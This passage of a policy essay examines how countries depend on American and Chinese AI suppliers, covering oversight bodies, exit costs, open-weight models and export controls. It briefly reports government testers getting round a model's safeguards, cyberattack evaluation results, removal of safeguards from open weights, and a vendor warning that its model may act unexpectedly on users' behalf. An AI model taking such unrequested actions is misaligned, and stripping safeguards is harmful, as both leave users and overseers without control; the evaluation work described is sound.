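| | Start a complaint | Obtain information | Impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No formal route | The company's current rules | Bad publicity |
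| System card | No formal route | Results of the company's chosen tests | Bad publicity, lost customers |
| Constitution or Model Spec | No formal route | Intended behaviour, which users can check | Bad publicity, lost customers |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No formal route | Little about the trustees' discussions | None; only trustees can replace the directors they elect |
| Paris Call | Through a signatory government, if it is willing | Incident alerts, if governments pass them on | No agreed penalty |

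AI companies are behind Meta in handling complaints. A user in Manila whose post is removed can ask the Oversight Board to review the decision, though the chance that it will is small. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can write to the developer but has no similar outside body to appeal to.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

AI is clearly an improvement on the social platforms in one respect. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests American companies' frontier models, some of them before release, whereas foreign governments usually learned about changes to Facebook's feed at the same time as its users.

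In an early example, the British institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. The American testers succeeded in most cases, using methods that were already public. The institutes published their findings in November, after the release, which they had no power to hold back. Other models of the time had the same weakness, so the finding was not evidence that Anthropic had been unusually careless.

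The institute can tell a developer about a flaw so that the developer can fix it before releasing the model to the public. It can also brief British ministers and security agencies, and publish its results, leaving out details that would help attackers or that it has agreed to keep confidential. But it is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to repair a safeguard or delay a release, and it sees models before release only if the developers agree. Companies still have some reason to act on its findings, because ministers could ask Parliament for stronger powers if companies ignored them.

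Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. The institute employs specialists who are hard to find elsewhere, and it can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons, which a developer needs to find out whether its model would help someone build one. The motive is again weaker for local harms. An Indonesian agency that wanted to test whether a model spread rumours about religious minorities would have less to offer an American developer in return for early access.

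Most countries have nothing comparable. When governments launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, its members were the EU and nine countries. Kenya was the only African member, and none were from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Even membership does not bring early access. Brazilians and Nigerians therefore depend on what the British and American governments decide to test and publish. They benefit when British testers find a way to extract instructions for a biological weapon and the developer blocks it. But the British institute answers to British ministers and voters, who have no particular reason to fund tests in Nigerian languages such as Hausa.

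### How far voluntary promises protect foreigners

These arrangements can be quicker than courts and more expert than most governments. The Board can decide an urgent case within 30 days, as it did in 2023 over a video of a hostage whom Hamas had seized in Israel. Its members include people who know the politics and law of the regions concerned. Governments can also start testing a new kind of AI model well before legislators agree on a law about it.

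Publicity can also harm a company. In the 1990s Nike came under pressure over sweatshops although it had not necessarily broken any law, and Grant and Keohane conclude that companies with well-known brands are more exposed to this pressure than others. AI companies may be even more exposed, because they sell to foreign banks and hospitals that can cancel their contracts. The Board similarly argues in its own defence that even when Meta rejects a recommendation, the facts it has brought out can help campaigners press for change later.

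But publicity is an unreliable sanction, because nothing ensures that the worst abuses get the most attention, and people in small, poor countries find it hardest to attract any. Companies also tend to give outsiders a say over individual cases but keep the largest decisions for themselves. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board criticised these changes as hasty, but only in April. Rooprai (2026) recounts in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* that many observers thought Meta was trying to please American conservatives and the incoming Trump administration. The relaxed rules also applied to users abroad, who had no part in the American election that seems to have prompted the change.

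The platform precedent therefore holds for sanctions, since foreigners cannot punish AI companies through the new arrangements, just as they could not punish Facebook through the ones it created. The precedent somewhat understates what foreigners can learn, because users can test public models themselves and at least one foreign government gets early access to some models. British testers might discover a fault that the developer has missed, which gives people abroad some protection even without a penalty. This protection is much weaker when the developer knows about the fault and releases the model anyway.

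Home governments can also override a company's promises. Meta has to obey the Board only when doing so is legal, and an AI company's promises have the same limit even if the company doesn't write it down. According to SecurityWeek, the US restrictions of June 2026 forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, although the company thought the measure unwarranted. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor the British institute could have kept those models running for a hospital in Nairobi.

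## What it costs to stop using a platform or an AI model

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could at least switch to another model. People with no vote over a service and nobody to complain to can still stop using it, and a company that expects unhappy customers to leave has a reason to treat them well. How much this protects foreigners depends on the exit cost, which is what a user or country loses by moving from a service to its next-best alternative.

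### Leaving, complaining and depending

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company or organisation gets worse. They can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting (voice). Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to go first. If a bank in Jakarta cancels its contract because a model handles Indonesian badly, the developer no longer hears from its most influential Indonesian critic, and people on the free version still have the same model.

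Hirschman had written about dependence between states 25 years earlier, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any state can threaten to stop trading with a partner, but the partner has reason to fear this only if it would lose a lot and could not easily find another buyer or supplier. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought much of what the small countries of south-eastern Europe exported but relied on each of them for little of its own trade. Few people read the book at the time, but in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen describes its recent revival and its central idea, the "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Hirschman later decided that he had made such dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry* he pointed out that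 the weaker country thinks about the relationship far more than the stronger one does, so it may work harder to escape than the stronger one does to keep it dependent.

Some philosophers have asked whether a right to leave could replace a vote. They work in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Philip Pettit argues that anyone who can interfere in another person's choices "with impunity and at will" dominates that person, even if they never interfere. Frank Lovett adds that domination is worse the more the victim depends on the relationship, and that dependence grows as leaving gets harder. On this view, Facebook's power to delete an account on a whim matters much less if the user has several equally good alternatives.

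Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, goes furthest in defending exit as a protection against domination. Pettit relies mainly on voice, and gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only with a day's notice. The friend who refuses to return it immediately is not dominating the owner, because the owner asked for this. Taylor replies that if many people offered to keep keys, on various terms, and the owner could drop any of them, voice would be "largely superfluous", because key-keepers who ignored their clients' wishes would lose those clients. Adam Smith made a similar point about tradesmen, who serve hundreds of customers and so do not depend absolutely on any one. Taylor accepts that leaving is not always easy, and wants governments to encourage competition and give people the means to leave. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice,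 and Public Reason*, more cautiously treats exit as a supplement to public debate.

Taylor's argument excuses the lack of a vote in some cases. A programmer in Lagos who can change models in an afternoon has little need for a say in how any one developer runs its business. But the translator in São Paulo can't switch, because only the clients use the model. Even for customers who can switch, competition protects only against individual companies. If OpenAI treats a customer badly, the customer can go to Anthropic or Google, but all three have to obey the US government, so switching gives little protection against that government.

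### Quitting a platform alone or together

Social media companies had rivals too, but network effects made it hard for their users to leave. A service has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people join, so each Facebook user stays partly because the others do.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 students at American colleges to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Real money was at stake, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly. The students first priced leaving alone, then leaving while the study also paid other participants at their university to leave. Finally, they said whether they wanted all participants, themselves included, to lose their accounts for the four weeks, and how much they would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it. The researchers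 promised to deactivate everyone's accounts in this way if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user would quit alone for | $59 | $47 |
| A user would quit for, if other participants were also paid to quit | $40 | $36 |
| A user would pay, to have all participants quit | $28 | $10 |
| A non-user would pay, to have all participants quit | $67 | $39 |
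| Users who would be better off if the service did not exist | 64% | 48% |

The average user thus wanted money to quit alone but would have paid to have everyone quit together. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the service why they still used it, and the most common reason was fear of missing out. This is a problem for Taylor's argument, which assumes that people's choices reveal what they want. Nearly all the TikTok users would have refused to quit alone without payment, and a company could easily mistake that refusal for satisfaction.

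The sums are less certain than the pattern. The students thought the mass shutdown of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening, and American students are not typical of the world's users. A shopkeeper who takes orders through Instagram would also lose business. The published version, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), still finds that users gain individually from using each service but are worse off because it exists.

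Even people who leave a platform on their own may lose less than they expect. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 each (Bownds, 2020, *Effects of social media on well-being*) to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they reported being happier. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. After the experiment they used Facebook less and valued it less, though Allcott and colleagues calculated that it was still worth a substantial amount to its users.

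These experiments suggest that a society could lose a platform with fairly little harm if everyone lost it at once, because users who leave together can also move somewhere else together. A government can arrange this by blocking the site, as Turkey did with YouTube. The harm would be greater in a country as reliant on Facebook as Myanmar was, and anywhere that campaigners had no other way to reach the public. Even there, people would mainly need a new place to meet online, which a local company could build without frontier chips.

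### Changing AI supplier

Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with map apps and got the opposite result. Students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, because a map is useful whether or not one's friends have it. Most uses of AI are like this. A model can summarise a contract equally well even if nobody else in the country uses it.

Competition can create a weaker version of the social media trap. An advertising agency that gives up AI alone may lose clients to agencies that keep it, though each might keep its market share if they all gave it up together. But clients would then pay more or get less work done, so society would still lose something. A clinic that stopped using AI to read X-rays would lose those readings no matter how many other clinics also stopped.

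Individual users already move easily between AI services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users of AI chat services, who used an average of 2.83 services each, although the sample was unusually keen on technology. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that software developers on OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models, commonly use several. The paper predicts that large companies will switch more slowly because they have tested their systems with a particular model.

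A customer who moves a long conversation to another AI provider can lose a discount. Providers keep a processed copy of recent text, called a cache, and charge much less to reuse it. In one experiment, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charge for a history that a DeepSeek model had already stored with the charge for sending the same history to a Qwen model for the first time. Qwen cost about 13 times as much for 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text) and 26 times as much for 200,000. The lost discount explains the increase, because DeepSeek would have charged almost twice as much as Qwen without its stored copy. The new provider also builds its own cache, so the customer does not pay the full price for every later message.

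The larger costs come from everything a company builds around the model. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what an essential public service may have to do when it leaves a cloud provider:

- rewrite its applications for a different interface
- transfer large amounts of data
- replace the services that check users' identities and monitor the system
- redo any fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job
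- retrain its staff

AI agents can make switching harder. Suppose an insurer has used an agent to process claims for a year. The insurer has written instructions for it, connected it to the payment system, and tested it on hundreds of difficult cases. The agent may also have built up a memory of earlier claims, stored on the provider's computers. A rival model might be just as capable, but the insurer would have to repeat much of this work before trusting it to process claims.

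Switching models can remain difficult even as prices fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as the price of using a model falls, providers look for profit in the interfaces and stored data around it, which are harder to move. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, makes switching easier, but each provider still has partly its own way of handling matters such as login. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a company that has built its product around a particular model can depend on one supplier even when several compete. It also notes that more companies are installing software that can send each request to a different model, which should reduce this dependence.

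*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching costs are substantial because many customers pay several times the price of an open-weight model. Some of them may just think the more expensive model is better. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also concludes that switching costs rise once people have built habits and working routines around a model.

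Governments can keep these costs down if they act before signing a contract. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026), in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, want public bodies to insist on open interfaces and data they can take to another supplier. They call an administration dependent, whatever its legal powers, if moving its health or welfare systems would be prohibitively expensive. Preparation matters more for AI because, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, an administrative order can remove a model without notice, usually leaving customers with no remedy under their contracts.

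### Italy's ban and the June suspension

Two interruptions give some evidence of what people lose when an AI service disappears. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effect on programmers who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), their first analysis, was published within weeks of Italy's ban and compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones. Before the ban, a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day. This chance fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Programmers without an affiliation were unaffected,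 and broader measures of output did not change significantly for either group. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had lost time looking for ways round the block, since Italians suddenly searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

A larger analysis replaced this one and reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, added Spain, followed more than 36,000 programmers, and used other measures of output. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' work, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request filed by a user) on a given day.

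The results also depended on experience, measured by the age of a programmer's GitHub account. Experienced programmers closed fewer issues, but their work otherwise changed little. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their work. ChatGPT may have hindered them with wrong answers, or it may just have distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors.

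The ban was a weak test of losing AI, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, and many could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The larger analysis covers only four working days after the ban, a limitation that *Beyond Code* (2025) also notes. Above all, the ChatGPT of 2023 was much worse at programming than today's models, so losing it probably did far less harm than losing a current model would.

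Fable 5, a much better model, was suspended for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. Hua counted how many of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, the projects accepted within seven days.

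Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on a standard programming test against Fable 5's 80.0%. The switch had almost no measurable effect on their work. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of accepted changes by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). These programmers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Many did not go back to Fable 5, which accounted for 82% of their labelled pull requests in the three days before the suspension but only 27% in the two weeks after it returned.

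Hua's measure could easily miss a real loss. Projects were already accepting more than nine in ten changes, so a better model had little room to improve the rate. Programmers also approved 95% of the changes themselves, so the acceptance rate is a weak measure of quality. And Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, too short for anyone to build a business around it. Hua's result is good evidence that losing the best model does little harm to programmers who still have the second-best from the same company, but a foreign customer who lost every American model would be in a very different position.

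Some customers may have switched to Chinese models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about traffic on OpenRouter, reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the suspension to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from zero to 6.7%. But a new and much cheaper GLM model came out on 16 June, so customers might have moved to it even without the suspension.

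### The loss to a whole economy

A simple formula shows why a country's exit cost can be so much larger than these studies suggest:

yearly loss as a share of output = s × d × (1 − a)

Here s is the share of the country's output that uses AI, d is the share of that output that would be lost without the AI, and a is the share of the loss that a substitute would restore. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

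| Illustration | s | d | a | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, good substitute | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Heavy use, good substitute | 40% | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| Heavy use, no substitute | 40% | 50% | 0% | 20% |

In a country with a yearly output of $500 billion, the three losses would be $1 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion. The first would be a nuisance, while the last would be worse than most depressions. The second and third differ only in the substitute available, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how good the rival suppliers are.

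A government cannot get these numbers from the Italian and American studies, which measure d and a together because programmers lost one tool and picked up another at the same time. The studies also cover only one occupation. If acceptance of code changes were a fair measure of output, even the top of Hua's interval would put d × (1 − a) below 5%, close to the 4% in the first illustration. A government still would not know how much d had risen since its companies first adopted AI, or what a would be if all the American models became unavailable at once.

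The loss d differs from the productivity gain from AI, though people often confuse the two. If AI raises a worker's output by 25%, from 100 units to 125, losing it removes 25 of the 125 units, so d is 20%. This assumes that the worker can go back to the old way of working. Some workers lose less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, perhaps because they had learned from it. But the outages were short, and the people who knew how to do the job were still there. A company that had dismissed its translators and let its old software lapse could lose far more than it had gained.

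The formula gives a steady yearly rate, but losses would probably be highest in the first weeks, while companies rewrote software and retrained staff. A short interruption would cost less in total. At a rate of 4% a year, a 19-day suspension would cost about 0.2% of a year's output, plus the cost of switching away and back.

The formula also treats each part of the economy separately, but losing the AI that schedules a port's cranes would delay factories that use no AI. A substitute that works well for one company may not work for a whole country, because everyone would want it in the same week and its supplier might run short of chips or raise prices. Output doesn't capture everything people care about, such as a late diagnosis or a successful cyberattack. The formula also leaves out the growth a country would give up if it had to manage with weaker models for years.

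Even so, the output a country would lose by stopping roughly indicates how much power a supplier has over it in Hirschman's sense. A country that would lose 0.2% of its output can refuse most demands. One that would lose 20% might accept high prices, unwelcome rules or political conditions without the supplier even threatening to cut it off. Cutting off a country would lose the supplier money too, but a small country's subscriptions might be a tiny part of its revenue. The social platforms never had this kind of power over a country. AI users can change services more easily than Facebook's users could, but the platform precedent badly understates how dependent their countries could become.

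## Rival suppliers: Chinese and open-weight models as a way out

Foreigners who disliked the American social platforms rarely had a good alternative. StudiVZ in Germany and Hyves in the Netherlands were popular before Facebook offered its site in German and Dutch, but both then lost most of their users. Most of the rivals that lasted had some protection. China blocked Facebook in 2009, two years before Tencent launched WeChat, so WeChat never had to compete with it at home. The Russian network VKontakte was available in Russian before Facebook was, and it had a huge stock of free music and films, much of it pirated. In 2022 the Russian government blocked Facebook too.

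Moving to a local rival could also put users under another state's power. The Russian social network VKontakte was one of the most popular websites in Ukraine. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left Russia in 2014 and says that Russia's security service had demanded data on the organisers of Ukrainian protests. Ukraine blocked the site in 2017.

A rival AI model can compete with the market leader more easily than a rival social platform can, because customers don't need their friends to use it too. Customers can choose among several American developers, Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and a few European ones, chiefly Mistral in France. The Europeans are well behind. According to CNAS figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China.

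Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A downloaded model keeps working even if its maker goes bankrupt or the maker's government turns hostile, whereas Ukrainians could not have kept a working copy of VKontakte.

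### How far open models trail

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, a month after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world and said its performance approached Fable's. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later released the weights under its own licence.

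The British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, checked one part of Moonshot's claim, the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

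| | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network: attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench by getting through earlier stages. It did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, which scored 24% and reached step 11 on the network. So Moonshot's claim did not hold for cyberattacks, although Kimi K3 was clearly better than earlier open models.

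The testers called these results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. They switched off the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers of those models would get less help with an attack than the table suggests. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a way through. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the difference between 0 and 20 flaws out of 41 is far too large to be luck.

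By a rough comparison, Kimi K3 in July matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from early in the year, a lag of about five months. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, though none could finish it. In July Kimi K3 completed just over half the steps of another simulation on average. The comparison assumes that the two simulations were about equally hard. The British institute had also compared two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones, and found that the gap in cyber ability had shrunk during 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). But closed models have improved since July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so Kimi K3 is now further behind.

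Cyberattack is one of the hardest tasks people give a model. A bank in Jakarta that wants contracts summarised would probably lose little by switching to Kimi K3, but a national cyber-defence team that has to find flaws before attackers do would lose much more. In the exit-cost formula, a substitute therefore restores a large share of the loss for routine work and a smaller share for security.

### Running a model at home

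A country that downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One running copy would need at least 35 H100s, or 18 if the operator compressed each parameter to half a byte, plus memory for the text that users send.

*Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts. That is $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The table applies those rates to Kimi K3 without compression.

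| | Chips | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 35 | $1.1–1.8 million | 46–63 kilowatts |
| A hundred copies, for ministries and hospitals | 3,500 | $105–175 million | 4.6–6.3 megawatts |

These sums are rough, because newer chips hold more memory and a small buyer may pay more per chip. But they fit the paper's own estimate that running open or licensed models for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many middle-income countries could afford that, and a canton or a hospital could manage with a much smaller model, as Ticino does. Training a frontier model costs far more. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

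The country also needs staff to test, adapt and operate models, for which *Sovereign by necessity?* budgets tens of millions of dollars a year. It budgets a few million more to adapt each model to a national language. This adaptation could help with languages such as Kikuyu that foreign developers neglect, if anyone can collect enough text.

Whoever runs the model also has to make it safe. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the testers asked, and anyone who holds the weights can train the safeguards out. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. Companies that rent a model get improvements from the developer, but a ministry that runs its own must install each new version and repeat its tests. Without new versions, the model will lack information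 about software flaws that researchers have found since its training.

AI chips are hard to get outside the United States and China, which CNAS estimates control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. That estimate matches the United Nations panel's figures for the largest clusters. In their study of compute sovereignty, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask where a data centre stands, which country's company owns it, and which country's company supplied its chips. A Kenyan data centre that Microsoft owned and filled with Nvidia chips would be Kenyan only by location. The Kenyan government could inspect it but could not make Nvidia deliver more chips.

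A country that runs a Chinese model on American chips still depends on the United States, but less dangerously. Washington can end access to a hosted American model in an afternoon. If it stopped chip exports, chips already in the country would keep working for years, and the country would mainly lose the chance to expand. Kazakhstan has experienced a mild version of this. US export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed its first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

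### The N-2 argument

If only two of the world's N states can hope to build the whole of AI for themselves, the other N-2 depend on one or both of them. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) call this the N-2 problem. They adapt it from an older complaint about the dollar, which leaves every country except the United States dependent on another country's currency.

They consider dependence on AI worse than dependence on the dollar, for three reasons. Hospitals, tax offices and armies are starting to use AI in their daily work, whereas countries need the dollar mainly for payments across borders. Switching is harder, because a country can rewrite its trade contracts in another currency fairly cheaply but cannot quickly rebuild the models, cloud services and chips that its courts and hospitals run on. And there is little time to build alternatives, since governments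 and companies are choosing suppliers and signing contracts now.

The argument about switching is right about chips but much weaker about models. A hospital that moves from Claude to Kimi K3 has to rewrite instructions and repeat tests, but it doesn't have to build a chip factory. Depending on two states is also very different from depending on one, because a good Chinese substitute weakens an American threat to withhold a model and limits what an American company can charge. This helps even countries that never switch, as long as the supplier believes they could.

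Even the United States and China depend on Dutch and Taiwanese chokepoints for the most advanced chips, but that does not help countries like Kenya or Peru.

A second supplier protects a country only if the first lets it buy from both. The United States has already used access to American technology to limit other countries' dealings with China. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. A country that signs such a deal gets better access to one supplier but loses some of its ability to threaten to switch to another.

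The US government might also try to restrict the Chinese models directly. In July, after reports that it was considering this, an association representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials asking that safeguards apply to how people use models instead of to their publication. The association accepted stricter rules for government systems that use models operated remotely by a foreign adversary, but opposed them for American companies that run published weights on their own machines. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Everyone involved had money at stake, since open models compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and companies that run open models need Nvidia's chips.

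If Washington restricted these models and pressed its allies to follow, a law-abiding hospital in an allied country might lose its fallback while criminals kept using them. *Sovereign by necessity?* therefore advises governments to keep their own lawfully obtained copies of the weights, and the means to run them, rather than rely on a website to keep offering them.

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that dependent states pool computing power. They compared seven economies and found that the EU and India are strong in making rules for technology but weak in producing it, while Taiwan, which makes the chips, has little power over the rules. A coalition could combine these strengths and share enough compute to keep its most important services running if a supplier withdrew. García-Herrero and Dutta anticipate the objection that this only spreads the same weakness over more countries, and reply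 that pooling would make dependence reversible without ending it, because members could survive a cut-off while they negotiated.

Open weights make this plan more practical because the coalition needs only enough chips to run a good model, not to train one. Its members would still have to agree in advance on who gets the shared chips in an emergency, when they would all want them at once.

### What Beijing could withhold

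Anyone who relies on Chinese open-weight models is betting that Chinese companies will keep publishing them. Xi Jinping, China's leader, endorsed openness at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi went on to stress security and control, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* warns that they may be too confident. Reuters had reported that month that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

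On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft:

- Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- Technology already in the public domain, including published weights, would be exempt.
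- Companies would need permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, with simpler licensing for open-source exports.
- Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, before the rules were final.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports a ban on exporting agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure, but few foreign customers would miss those agents. The effect of the data rule is uncertain because foreign users can't tell what data a model was trained on, and officials could interpret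 "important data" broadly.

The first decisions were permissive. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it can cut it off.

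The American order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using a running service, while the Chinese draft would leave services alone and control the transfer of the technology, a distinction that *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also draws. The Chinese draft would control the form of supply that protects foreigners best, even though it sounds gentler. A company in Lagos that uses DeepSeek through its website depends on China as completely as a ChatGPT user depends on the United States, unless it has a copy of the weights.

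China still has strong reasons to let its companies publish their models. Free models attract users who would otherwise choose closed American ones, and Luong describes how wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Those reasons could weaken as models become more dangerous. The commerce ministry justified the controls partly by citing the risk of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, and an open model could help someone attack China. Beijing is therefore most likely to hold back the models that a foreign cyber-defence team would want most.

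Existing copies would lose value slowly. A country that stored Kimi K3 in July 2026 had a model about five months behind the best closed ones. If Chinese companies published nothing better, that copy would be about 17 months behind a year later, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a European or Indian laboratory could eventually build a replacement fairly cheaply, but it would only match the old model's performance.

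A model's weights also reflect some of its maker's choices. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends no patient records to China, but the model may still avoid subjects that Chinese law makes sensitive. The hospital's staff can retrain it on topics they think to check, but ruling out a flaw that somebody planted in it is much harder.

### Sovereign AI for sale

The dominant American companies have begun selling "sovereign AI", products marketed as a way for countries to depend less on companies like them. Meinhardt and colleagues examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Nvidia reportedly makes about $30 billion from these sales, 14% of its revenue. By June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries from Ecuador to Vietnam.

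| Product | What the buyer gains | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | Chips at home, often run by the national phone company | Control of future chips, and software that is costly to leave |
| American cloud with extra controls | Local storage, and in some cases encryption keys that the seller does not hold | Ownership and operation, under US law |
| Cloud run by a local partner | Local operators and better protection from US demands for data | The underlying technology |
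| Disconnected cloud | A system that can run without the seller's global network | The underlying technology |
| OpenAI for Countries | Adapted models and local data storage, sometimes a local data centre | The models, which the buyer cannot inspect or modify |

Protection against spying is different from protection against a cut-off. If customers hold the encryption keys, Microsoft cannot read their data, but it can still stop the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that the companies could be subject to such an order. Partner-run clouds give more protection. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's technology under French control. Amazon's European cloud is separate from its other systems and has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon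 still owns it.

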